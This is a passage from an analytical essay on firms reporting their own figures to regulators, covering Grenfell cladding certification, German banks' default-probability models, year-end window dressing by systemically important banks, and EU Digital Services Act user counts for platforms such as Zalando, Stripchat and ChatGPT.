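Kingspan, whose K15 foam made up a small part of Grenfell Tower's insulation, relied on an outdated test result rather than altering a test. A wall with K15 behind cement-based panels passed in 2005. Kingspan then changed how it made the foam, and walls with the new version performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. The company kept using the 2005 pass to sell the new foam for tall buildings of any design, and did not withdraw the test report until 2020. Building reported that when Wintech, a façade consultancy, questioned the use of K15, a Kingspan technical manager wrote in an internal email that the company would sue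 if Wintech wasn't careful.

### Why the certifiers missed it

Few architects read fire test reports. Most relied instead on certificates, which the Inquiry said had become a powerful marketing tool. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body, certified Reynobond and K15. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, certified RS5000 and K15. An LABC certificate from 2009 wrongly described K15 as a material of limited combustibility.

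The certifiers relied on what the manufacturer sent them. The BBA could confirm that a class B result was genuine, which it was, but it had no list of every test Arconic had run, so it could not tell from the file that one was missing. Like cannabis laboratories, the certifiers also had a reason to accommodate their customers, who could go elsewhere. The Inquiry found that both bodies had put their customers' wishes ahead of rigour, and that the UK's accreditation service, which was supposed to supervise such certifiers, relied too much on them to be candid.

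Wintech had doubts, and the National House Building Council, which inspects much of the country's new housing, raised serious concerns about the insulation before changing its position in 2016. By then builders had used these materials on many towers, and any inspector who refused them would have had to say what should happen to the buildings already finished.

Even if every test is run honestly, a manufacturer can mislead a certifier by disclosing only the passes. If a product has a 20 percent chance of passing each test, because materials and conditions vary, a company that tests it five times has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one pass. If the company shows only that result, the certifier sees a perfect record. The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator a product's full testing history, and that certificates include all the test results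 behind them. This works only if the regulator can learn about tests from someone other than the manufacturer, such as the laboratories.

The government took a simpler approach for tall blocks of flats. Since December 2018, most materials in the outer walls of new blocks over 18 metres have had to be class A2 or better, so a builder can no longer use a large-scale test to justify combustible foam there. Class A2 includes a limit on the heat a material contains, which is much harder to influence than the temperature at one spot on a wall, though a seller could still submit an unrepresentative sample.

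### What the companies answered

Arconic rejects the finding. It has said the panels were legal to sell and safe to use as a building material, and that it did not conceal information from or mislead any certification body, customer or the public. This denial is hard to reconcile with a certificate that omitted the cassette result, though Arconic fairly points out that others designed the wall and chose the panels.

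Celotex told the Inquiry that its marketing literature clearly stated the basis on which RS5000 was acceptable, according to Building. It has also said that the wall described in its marketing passed a new test it commissioned after the fire. If so, the foam could pass without hidden boards in that one design, but Grenfell used a different design, and the later result doesn't excuse the earlier report.

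Kingspan has acknowledged serious past failings in its UK insulation business but says they did not cause the Grenfell Tower fire. Its opening statement relied on government tests after the fire, in which flames spread rapidly over the Arconic panels even with non-combustible insulation behind them. This is a strong argument on causation, since the Inquiry's first report, in 2019, also named the panels as the principal reason the fire climbed so fast. Regardless of what caused the Grenfell fire, the false claims about Kingspan's K15 insulation affected every other tall building that used it.

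### One substance, several classes

EU law leaves most decisions about how hazardous a chemical is to the companies that sell it. A supplier compares the available evidence with legal criteria, picks the hazard classes, and notifies the European Chemicals Agency, which publishes the results in an inventory. For some substances, especially those that can cause cancer, the EU sets a binding classification. For the rest, the inventory often lists several different classifications for the same substance.

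The choice affects which quantity threshold applies. Under the Seveso Directive, the EU's counterpart to the EPA's programme, duties begin at 5 tonnes for substances in the most severe category of acute toxicity and at 50 tonnes for the next one down, so a plant with 30 tonnes is covered only if its substance is in the most severe category. For substances that are toxic when swallowed, the boundary between the two categories is a lethal dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Toxicologists estimate lethal doses from animal studies, and two good studies of the same substance could easily give estimates on either side of the boundary, such as 4 and 6.

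So suppliers can disagree for legitimate reasons. They may rely on different studies, or lack access to one that a competitor owns. The law doesn't generally require them to run new toxicity tests for classification, so a supplier with little data may lawfully leave a hazard out. Products with the same name can also differ. Some petroleum naphthas count as carcinogens only if they contain at least 0.1 percent benzene, so refineries that remove the benzene should notify a different class from those that don't. Other entries are out of date, or were copied from a supplier's safety sheet by an importer who didn't check the evidence.

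Showing manipulation would require a narrower comparison between suppliers whose products have the same composition and who have the same data. It would be suspicious if those who stood to gain most from the milder class chose it more often. Agreement between suppliers doesn't prove honesty either, because importers who copy the same lenient assessment will also agree. A 2024 revision of the law requires suppliers to give a reason when they depart from the most severe classification in the inventory. This gives officials a place to start looking, but suppliers still supply the reasons themselves.

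## Banks that measure their own risk

A bank that measures the risk of a loan has to forecast whether the borrower will fail, whereas a chemical supplier that classifies its own product works from studies of the substance. Since 2007, international rules have let large banks use their own forecasts to calculate how much of their funding must come from their owners. Nobody can check such a forecast when the bank makes it, just as outsiders often can't check an AI developer's finding that its model lacks some dangerous ability.

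### What capital is for

A bank lends mostly other people's money. If it makes loans of 100 euros with 8 euros from its shareholders and 92 from depositors and other creditors, the 8 euros are its capital, and the shareholders bear the first 8 euros of any losses. Any losses beyond that fall on the creditors, or on the government if it steps in. Because governments insure deposits and have rescued large banks, creditors have little reason to watch what a bank does, and its owners can gain from borrowing more and taking bigger risks than is good for everyone else. Capital requirements make the owners risk more of their own money.

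The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees the international minimum. Its first agreement, in 1988, gave each class of asset a fixed risk weight, and the requirement was

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

An unsecured loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed 80,000 euros of capital for a 1 million euro loan, whether the company was very safe or nearly bankrupt. Since risky companies pay more interest, the rule rewarded banks for choosing the riskier borrowers within a class.

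Basel II, which took effect in 2007, offered banks a model-based alternative to fixed risk weights. Under this approach, a loan's risk weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD) within a year. In the simpler version, banks estimate only the PD. In the advanced version, they also estimate how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for a typical German borrower. A PD of 0.38 percent means a risk weight of 65 percent, or about 52,000 euros of capital for an unsecured loan of 1 million. A PD of 0.54 percent means a risk weight of 76 percent, or about 61,000 euros. The weight rises steeply among the safest borrowers and more slowly after that, so a small cut in a low PD lowers the capital requirement much more than the same cut in a high one.

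Banks design these models and supervisors approve them. Many banks have more than 100, with thousands of parameters between them.

### The same firm at two banks

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied adopted the model-based approach, because it required an expensive risk-management system. These were the largest banks, and they made about half of the loans in the data. Each bank divided its loans into portfolios, and the supervisor approved the models for one portfolio at a time, so the full switch typically took up to five years. In the meantime the bank calculated capital for some loans from its own PDs and for others from the fixed weights, but it reported PDs for both.

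This allowed an unusually clean comparison of banks' estimates for the same borrower. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks in 2010. One holds the loan in a portfolio that has already switched, so a lower PD reduces the capital it needs. The other is still waiting for approval for its portfolio, and the PD doesn't affect its capital requirement. Both banks are estimating the same thing, because German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. Collateral can make one loan safer than another, but it doesn't affect the PD.

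Behn and colleagues used the Bundesbank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros, for 2008 to 2012, and estimated

log PD = firm-year effect + bank-year effect + δ × D + loan controls + error

where D is 1 if the PD counts towards capital and 0 if it doesn't. The firm-year effect removes everything about the toolmaker in 2010, including the state of the economy. The bank-year effect removes any general optimism at one bank. The remaining difference, δ, measures how much lower PDs are when they affect capital.

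The banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were 22 to 29 percent lower. Correcting the typical PD of 0.38 percent for this would raise it to between 0.49 and 0.54 percent, and the capital requirement would rise by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The banks' record of predicting defaults points the same way:

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | PD counted towards capital | PD did not count |
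|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Germany had a recession in this period, and forecasts based on good years tend to be too low in a recession. But the same banks' forecasts remained accurate where they had no effect on capital requirements, and the gap between the two groups of loans lasted through the recovery.

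To estimate the missing capital, Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default and replaced those probabilities with actual default rates.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per 100 euros, reported PD | Capital per 100 euros, actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
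| 0.4 to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In total, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros, or 76 percent more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. The group with the lowest PDs accounts for 24.4 billion of this.

The 76 percent figure is less certain than the result for firms with two banks. Sorting loans by reported PD puts many accidental underestimates in the lowest group, so even honest errors would make the PDs there too low on average. The same errors would make the PDs in the highest group too high, but defaults there were still 1.2 times the reported PD. The banks therefore did underestimate risk overall, though the method may exaggerate how much capital was missing.

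### What the interest rates revealed

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than their PDs implied. Even for the same firm in the same year, loans whose PDs counted towards capital carried higher rates. A bank that believed its own low PD would have had no reason to charge more, and competition should have pushed it to charge less. Lenders don't report rates to the German credit register, so the supervisor could not make this comparison. Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from repayment patterns and the interest in firms' accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 observations.

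Higher rates can have other causes. A bank might charge more for loans that tend to default at the same time, since these are riskier for it than loans that default independently. In that case, the model-based loans should have defaulted less than the others in good years and more in bad ones. They defaulted more in both, by a fairly steady margin. Higher rates also don't prove that the staff who estimated the default probabilities knew they were too low, because different staff may have priced the loans.

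Differences between banks are harder to explain as innocent error. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm in the same year, and so did banks that earned more of their income from lending. The underestimation disappeared in the quarter of loans made by the best-capitalised banks. Among the 45 banks, larger ones underestimated less, though Behn and colleagues had made no prediction about the effect of size.

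### Bias without a false entry

When a portfolio switched to the model-based approach, the probabilities of default that banks assigned to existing borrowers did not change significantly.

The underestimation appeared in new loans. Behn and colleagues compared model-based loans from the year after the reform with those from the year before. In 2009, defaults exceeded reported PDs by about 0.8 percentage points more on the newer loans than on the older ones, and in 2010 by about 1 point more. Among loans still under the fixed weights, newer and older ones showed no such difference, so generally careless lending in 2007 can't explain it.

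If a bank had lowered its estimate of a firm's probability of default (PD) on the day the estimate began to affect its capital requirement, a supervisor would have asked why. A new loan has no earlier PD to compare. Researchers could find the true headcount of French firms that reported 49 employees on a tax form because it appeared in other records, but no record contains a borrower's true PD. Even a default doesn't show that the estimate was too low, since a firm with a PD of 0.1 percent can still default.

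PDs can therefore be too low as a group even if no entry is false. The models use accounting data and softer information, such as the quality of a firm's management. A loan officer who has heard that a good finance director is leaving can omit this without entering anything false. Behn and colleagues think the reform gave banks a reason to overlook this kind of bad news, though they have no direct evidence of it.

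Competition can produce the same bias. Suppose three banks assess a firm whose true PD is 1 percent, and their models, each correct on average, give 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 percent. The bank with the 0.7 percent estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the firm's business, and the register records a PD of 0.7 percent. Over thousands of firms, the recorded PDs are too low even though every bank reported exactly what its model produced. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is consistent with the finding that banks using models expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, with the largest increase to firms with low PDs. But a bank that wins a loan because it is too optimistic should charge less than its rivals, and these banks charged more. The winner's curse may have contributed to the low PDs, but it doesn't explain the higher interest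 rates.

Banks could also have favoured models that underestimated the probability of default for safe firms and overestimated it for risky ones. Such a model can predict the right number of defaults overall, which is usually what supervisors test, and still reduce the capital a bank needs, because risk weights are more sensitive to that probability for safe firms. This can only be part of the explanation, because the banks' models also predicted too few defaults overall.

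Behn and colleagues also considered whether rigid rules caused the mismatch. Banks had to keep using the models that supervisors had approved, and too many manual corrections would have attracted attention, so the PDs might have gone out of date while interest rates adjusted freely. If so, the mismatch should have been smaller at banks with more freedom. Under the advanced version, which leaves more to the bank, risk weights were lower while loan losses and interest rates were higher, so more freedom seems to have made the mismatch worse. This evidence is fairly weak, because the PDs themselves were less biased under the advanced version in three of the five years, and the differences were mostly not significant after controlling for the firm and the bank.

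Supervisors could have missed the pattern without being close to the banks, though Behn and colleagues can't rule out that they were. In a portfolio of 200 loans with a reported default probability of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one default in a year is 18 percent if the reported figure is right and 63 percent if the true probability is five times as high. One default therefore proves little, and a supervisor who judges each model separately may need many years of data. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they pooled the loans of all 45 banks.

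They don't accuse any bank of outright fraud. They also doubt that models written by the supervisor would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too.

### A surcharge that rises in steps

Capital rules also contain ordinary thresholds. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a capital surcharge for global systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage around the world. Each bank's score is a weighted average of its share of global activity in areas such as cross-border lending, payments and derivatives. Scores are in hundredths of a percent, so 230 points means roughly 2.3 percent of the world total.

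| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | none |
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

For a bank with 500 billion euros of risk-weighted assets, going from 229 to 230 points adds 2.5 billion euros to its capital requirement. Banks do cross these thresholds. In the 2025 list, Deutsche Bank moved down a step while Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China each moved up one, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

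Banks measure most of the indicators on the last day of their financial year, so a bank can shrink for a few days in December and grow back in January. Derivatives are convenient to shrink because the score counts their notional amount, which is the sum used to calculate payments and is usually far larger than the money at risk. A bank with 8 percent of the world's derivatives gets about 53 points from them. Cutting its holdings by a fifth would remove about 11 points.

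### How much the largest banks cut in December

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks that hold about 97 percent of the world's privately traded derivatives. It compares 15 banks that were usually no more than 40 points below a surcharge step with 55 that were further away or above one. Before the surcharge began to apply in 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end. The 55 continued to do so afterwards, but the 15 made larger cuts, which reached more than 20 percent in 2019 and were nearly 15 percent in 2021.

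Naylor and colleagues attribute an extra cut of 8 percentage points to the surcharge, after allowing for size, business model, capital and country. The 15 banks held 351 trillion euros of derivatives, so the extra cut comes to about 30 trillion euros each year, or roughly half of the total fall at year-end. Estimates for the larger banks alone were between 6 and 11 points. Repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds, showed a similar pattern, but the statistical evidence was weak.

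The comparison before and after 2016 addresses the most obvious objection, that business slows in late December anyway. As further evidence, some large banks face a national surcharge that is higher than the global one, so a lower global score saves them nothing, and these banks cut their derivatives less than the others.

The trillions may be too high, however. Naylor and colleagues define the size of the cut as

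((Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)) / (0.5 × (Q3 + Q1))

where Q4 is the year-end amount and Q3 and Q1 are the amounts a quarter earlier and later. For a bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100, this gives 20 percent, although the bank cut only 10. If they calculated it in this way, the surcharge explains about 15 trillion euros and not 30. The formula may just be a misprint, because a note elsewhere in the paper treats a value of minus 100 percent as a doubling, which fits the ordinary definition. The estimate that the surcharge explains about half of the fall holds either way.

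The grouping is also imperfect because it relies on scores from year-end figures, which already include any cuts. A bank that cuts heavily is therefore more likely to fall just below a step and be in the group of 15, which could inflate the difference between the groups.

These banks don't pile up at 229 points as French firms do at 49 employees. A bank's score depends on what every other bank reports, so a bank can't know exactly where its score will land, and the banks that cut most seem to leave themselves a margin. Banks slightly above a step cut less than those slightly below one. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks slightly above expect supervisors, who can move a bank up a step by judgement, to put them back if they drop below it.

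Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, used quarterly reports from 166 EU banks between 2014 and 2020 to approximate what the scores that determine the surcharge would have been at other times of year. Scores fell at year-end by about 5 points across all banks and by nearly 20 among the largest, with some falling by more than 70. Without the dip, up to 13 banks would have faced tougher requirements in at least one year, ten through a higher surcharge and three through a surcharge they had escaped. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the dip lowered required capital by more than 31 billion euros a year.

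They note that taxes, contributions to deposit insurance and rescue funds, and customers closing their own positions can all shrink a bank in December, but that the surcharge is too low whatever the banks intended. The scores are relative, so when one bank cuts its activity, the others' scores rise, which gives them a stronger reason to cut too.

In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a Bundesbank study of large banks in several jurisdictions, Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that banks subject to the surcharge cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early in the new year. The pattern was strongest among banks that were near a step in the surcharge or had high surcharges. The reversal is important because a bank that had decided to become smaller would not grow back in January.

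### Why American data show less

Migueis and Peirce (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk posed by the activities of GSIBs*, found only "limited evidence" that banks manage their activities to avoid a higher surcharge. They tested whether each indicator grew more slowly over the following year when a bank's score was within about 5 percent of a step in the surcharge, using 40 banks worldwide and, separately, the eight American banks on the list. In the worldwide sample, trading securities grew 18.7 percentage points less at banks about to cross into a higher step, but the paper found no effect for derivatives. Of the 24 estimates for banks about to cross, only three were negative and significant at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce about one, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

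This is consistent with the other studies, because Migueis and Peirce compared one year-end with the next. A bank that holds 100 in the autumn and reports 85 every December shows no yearly growth, just like one that reports 100 every December. Their result suggests that banks near a step don't hold back their growth much, whereas Naylor and colleagues found that they hide some of their size on the reporting date. This is what Slemrod's ranking of responses would predict, with timing first and real changes last.

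In a published reply to the regulators, the Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight American banks, compared how scores changed between September and December at its members and at 29 smaller American banks from 2018 to 2023. The smaller banks' scores are far too low to incur the surcharge, so they have no reason to manage them. In both groups, some scores rose and some fell, and the Forum saw no clear difference between the groups.

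Comparing the two groups is sensible, but the test is too weak to be conclusive. The Forum judged a chart by eye and didn't separate banks near a step from the rest. It also looked at the whole score. If derivatives make up the standard one-fifteenth of a bank's score, a 20 percent cut in them lowers the score by little more than 1 percent, which ordinary changes in business could easily hide. The Forum wrote that the regulators' research had failed to consider other reasons for year-end changes, but Naylor and colleagues did consider them when they compared the banks' behaviour before and after 2016. The Forum is right that intent can't be inferred from the figures, and that banks have other reasons to shrink in December. Naylor and colleagues estimate that those reasons explain about half of the fall.

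American rules also give banks somewhat different incentives. The eight banks calculate a second score, and the higher of the two surcharges applies. The second score multiplies most of a bank's own amounts by fixed coefficients, so it doesn't depend on what other banks do. One of its components, short-term funding from financial markets, is already an average. The score also rises as the economy grows, even if a bank becomes no more important to the financial system. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. The upward trend could also make a December cut hard to see.

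European banks have an extra reason to cut repos. Naylor and colleagues cite research showing that EU banks could calculate their leverage ratio, a simpler capital measure, from balances on the last day of the quarter, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. EU banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. In Naylor and colleagues' own data, euro-area banks show sharp year-end dips in both repos and derivatives, while American banks' dips are sharpest in derivatives. The two sets of findings therefore seem to differ partly because of the rules and partly because of what each study measured. Only eight American banks are on the list, so a test of them alone can't be very precise.

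### Averages and floors

The obvious remedy for window dressing is to measure banks all year. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 20 percent for the last two weeks of the year, a year-end figure falls by 20 percent but a daily average by only about 0.8 percent. To lower the daily average by 20 percent, the bank would have to stay smaller all year, which is the real reduction regulators want. An average of the four quarter-ends would be easier to manipulate, because the bank could make a brief cut at the end of each quarter.

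There is some evidence that averaging works, including the contrast between EU banks and others in the repo market. Garcia and colleagues also cite a study of American banks in the 1970s and 1980s in which much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared after regulators began to use quarterly averages. The main drawback is extra reporting. Banks also dispute the need for averaging. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three trade associations for financial firms, told the Basel Committee that its proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing.

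The Committee proposed in March 2024 that banks report averages over the year, according to Finadium's summary. The list published in 2025 still used figures from the end of the 2024 financial year, according to the Basel Committee. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (2023) had proposed averages of daily or monthly values for some indicators. It proposed averages again in March 2026, and also wants to reduce the "cliff effects" between steps (Federal Reserve, 2026). The public could comment until 18 June 2026.

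Unlike averages, smaller steps would leave banks a reason to shrink on the reporting date, though they would weaken the incentive to stay below any one threshold. Suppose a bank's capital surcharge rose by 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points of its score, instead of 0.5 for every 100. Dropping below a threshold would lower the surcharge by only a fifth as much, but there would be five times as many thresholds, and every bank would be close to one. A bank that cut its score by 20 points in December would still lower its surcharge by 0.1 percentage points.

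In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on minimum values for the probabilities of default (PDs) that banks enter in their models, and on an output floor that stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. Once a bank is at the floor, a lower PD no longer reduces its capital requirement. Above the floor, the incentive to lower PDs is unchanged. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49 percent for model-based loans and about 62 percent for loans under the standard approach. The loans were not the same, but a bank with those averages would have had risk-weighted assets at about 80 percent of the standard amount, so the floor would not have affected it. In 2021 Behn and colleagues wrote that major jurisdictions had yet to put these changes into effect and that bank lobby groups were resisting them.

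Supervisors have also scrutinized the models more closely. From 2017 the European Central Bank used about 100 staff to carry out more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models.

American regulators proposed a more drastic change in March 2026. The largest banks would use standard weights for credit risk instead of their own models, according to RegAlert (2026), a service that tracks regulatory notices. The law firm Freshfields reports that the agencies expected the whole package, which includes the new surcharge rules, to modestly reduce capital in the banking system. Standard weights leave a bank much less to estimate, but they bring back some of the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. A bank needs the same capital for equal loans to two borrowers in the same class, even if one is far more likely to default, and it earns more by lending to the riskier one.

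## Online platforms that count their own users

The European Union uses the number of people who use an online service each month to decide which services face its strictest rules, and it asks the services to work out that number themselves. Unlike a bank's forecast of default risk, this number describes the past, but it is still hard to establish. The same person may visit from a phone and a laptop, some visitors are bots, and only the platform has the full records.

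The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online, sets extra rules for "very large online platforms", which average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Search engines have the same threshold. Platforms publish their own user counts every six months, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates those that reach the threshold. A designated platform must assess the risks it poses to society, undergo independent audits, keep a public register of its advertisements and give researchers access to data (Rijo 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide sales.

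Designated services also pay the Commission a supervisory fee in proportion to their number of users, so even a service well above the threshold saves money by counting fewer people.

### Who counts as a user

The DSA counts "active recipients", meaning people who ask a platform to host information or who are exposed to information it hosts. Garot (2026) explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, reads this definition broadly. A platform can't leave out people who never registered, bought nothing, refused cookies or came through an app. It can leave out bots where possible, and accidental visits in which the person saw nothing. It should avoid counting anyone twice, but without tracking its users.

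This leaves platforms a good deal of choice. The court noted that the minimum length of a visit could reasonably range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. A platform with many short visits would report far fewer users with a 45-second minimum than with a 3-second one, and neither figure would be false. Platforms gain less than banks from changing the timing, because the count is an average over several months.

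The Commission could remove much of platforms' choice in how they count users by adopting a binding method, but it has issued only guidance. In cases that Meta and TikTok brought over their fees, the General Court ruled that the Commission had to adopt one method for all purposes in a binding act. The Commission has appealed.

### Zalando and the visitors it couldn't separate

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and goods from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' listings make it a platform under the DSA. Zalando had about 83.3 million monthly users in the EU and couldn't tell which of them had seen an outside seller's listing. It therefore multiplied the total by those sellers' share of its sales, 37 percent, and got about 30.8 million, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The Commission used the full 83.3 million and designated Zalando in April 2023.

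Outside sellers' share of sales is a poor substitute for the share of visitors who see their listings, since a customer who buys one coat may have looked at ten. If 37 percent of the listings a visitor sees come from outside sellers, a visitor who looks at two has a 60 percent chance (1 − 0.63²) of seeing at least one from an outside seller. If every visitor looked at two, about 50 million people would count toward the threshold. Zalando could be below it only if fewer than 54 percent of its visitors saw an outside seller's listing.

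The General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge in September 2025. Because Zalando could not separate the people who had seen these listings from those who had not, the Commission could treat all of them as exposed (Euronews, 2025). The reasoning, Garot explains, is that an overestimate does little harm when the only question is whether a platform has reached 45 million users, whereas an underestimate could let a platform escape rules the law intended for it.

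The EPA similarly assumes that a factory's boiler runs all year unless the permit limits its hours. In both cases the uncertainty counts against the firm, which is usually the only party that can reduce it. This gives firms that would otherwise gain from a vague count a reason to improve their records.

Zalando's best objection was that platforms are treated unequally if each chooses its own counting method. A cautious platform may overcount and face the strict rules while a bolder competitor undercounts and escapes them. The court accepted that some platforms might overestimate their users, but did not consider this a reason to annul the designation. The objection is still a good one where nobody checks the competitor's figure. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

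### Stripchat and the use of outside data

The Commission does not have to accept a platform's figure. Garot lists three sources it may use: the count the platform publishes, information that the Commission or a national regulator requests, and any other information available to the Commission. The most detailed test of this power so far concerns Stripchat, a pornography site operated by the Cypriot company Technius.

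Technius declared 31.8 million monthly users for Stripchat in February 2023. It started with visitor estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb and removed people who visited from several devices. It then cut the result by 49 percent to exclude "bounces", visits that end after one page, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission objected that Similarweb's unique-visitor figure already filtered out many bounces, so Technius was subtracting them twice. Without the extra cut, Stripchat had more than 62 million users, and the Commission designated it on 20 December 2023.

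A bounce rate is also misleading as a count of people, because it usually describes visits. Someone who leaves at once on Monday but stays for an hour on Tuesday is a user. If every visit independently had a 49 percent chance of being a bounce, and everyone visited five times, only about 3 percent of people (0.49⁵) would bounce every time.

The General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026. It found that Technius's method had artificially reduced the number of users, and that the Commission had relied on the same Similarweb data that Technius considered reliable, according to Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande*. Legal 500 adds that the Commission did not have to clean the data further, for example to allow for visitors who disguise their location, when Technius had not done so. The court also rejected Technius's argument that Google Trends data would have shown that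 the Commission was wrong, because Technius had not raised it before the designation and Google Trends reflects only searches on Google.

But Similarweb later revised its method and put Stripchat's audience for the same period at 37.3 million, below the threshold, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026). The Commission ended the designation in May 2025. Technius still wanted the court to annul the designation from the start, but the court held that a decision's legality depends on the information available when it is made.

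The revised figure is much closer to what Technius declared than to what the Commission found. That may be luck, since the 49 percent cut was hard to defend on the evidence available in 2023. But the case shows that a regulator can correct a company's calculation properly and still get the wrong answer. The Commission was recalculating from estimates that Technius had chosen, and had no independent measurement like the satellite data on Chinese power plants.

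Companies that prepare their evidence early also have an advantage under this procedure. A platform has ten working days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. Technius said this was too short, but the court said a platform should already have the information, since it has to calculate its user numbers.

### Pornhub and Telegram

The Commission designated Pornhub on the same day as Stripchat. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said the decision came as a surprise given its "significantly lower published figures", according to Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024). Aylo put Pornhub's user count for January 2024 at 32 million, according to AFP's *Pornhub processa UE por lei de conteúdos digitais* (2024). In November 2025, Aylo told the General Court that the Commission had relied on flawed data. The court had not ruled by the end of July 2026.

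Aylo's other complaint shows what a platform can gain by staying below the threshold. Aylo was willing to compile the register of advertisements for regulators and approved researchers, but not to make it public. In *Aylo Freesites v Commission* (2024), it argued before the General Court that a public register would reveal its strategy to competitors and drive advertisers to other sites. The court's president considered the argument serious enough to need a full hearing, but the EU courts refused to suspend the duty to publish in the meantime. Aylo therefore had a strong commercial reason to want a low count, though this doesn't show that its count was wrong.

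Telegram is a messaging app with public channels, through which anyone can broadcast to a large audience. Only the channels count towards the DSA threshold. In 2024, after French police arrested Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, some Commission officials doubted the company's figures and tried to verify them with external sources, according to the Irish Examiner's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million*. In February 2025 Telegram published a more detailed breakdown and said its channels had "significantly fewer than 45 million" monthly users in the EU. A Commission spokesperson noted that Telegram put itself below the threshold, and it remained outside the stricter class at that point.

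Designation can take a long time even when nobody disputes the figure. That week, Meta had just declared 46.8 million users for WhatsApp's channels, but the Commission did not designate them until January 2026, relying on a newer figure of 51.7 million.

### Declared figures on both sides of the line

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and also designated the discussion site Reddit and the games platform Roblox. All three had declared themselves over the threshold and have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation covers the ChatGPT service, while the Commission's power to designate the AI models behind such services comes from a different law, the AI Act.

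| Service | Company's own figure, millions of monthly EU users | Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando, outside sellers only | 30.8 | Rejected |
| Stripchat | 31.8 | Rejected |
| Pornhub | 32 | Disputed, case pending in July 2026 |
| Roblox | 46.6 | Accepted |
| WhatsApp channels | 46.8 | Accepted, designated on a later figure |
| Reddit | 57.2 | Accepted |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 | Accepted |

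The figures for the three newest designations come from Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

These numbers don't look like bunching. The disputed counts are around 30 percent below the threshold, and no company in the table declared 44 million. Two companies declared figures only just above the threshold, though a slightly stricter definition of a visit might have put them below it. Perhaps they saw little point in delaying for a few months, since WhatsApp's channels gained about 5 million users in the next half-year. The disputed figures from Zalando and Stripchat each came from one questionable step that removed half or more of the audience, which suggests that a company able to choose such a step doesn't need to aim for 44.9 million.

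The seven services in the table are too few to support a bunching estimate, and they are there because the Commission designated them. Researchers could in principle use the published counts to study platforms on both sides of the threshold, which the EPA's chemical register doesn't allow. But few platforms have tens of millions of European users, and each has counted them in its own way.

### One browser or three

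The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a related EU competition law, imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. The usual test is 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It applies to each service separately, so companies can try to stay below the threshold by dividing a product.

Apple argued in 2023 that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version was large enough to be designated. The Commission decided that September that Safari was a single browser because it did the same job on every device. It also pointed out that Apple's own marketing presented Safari as the same browser on different devices. Like the division of adjoining flats in Jerusalem, the division of Safari existed mainly for the purpose of the rule.

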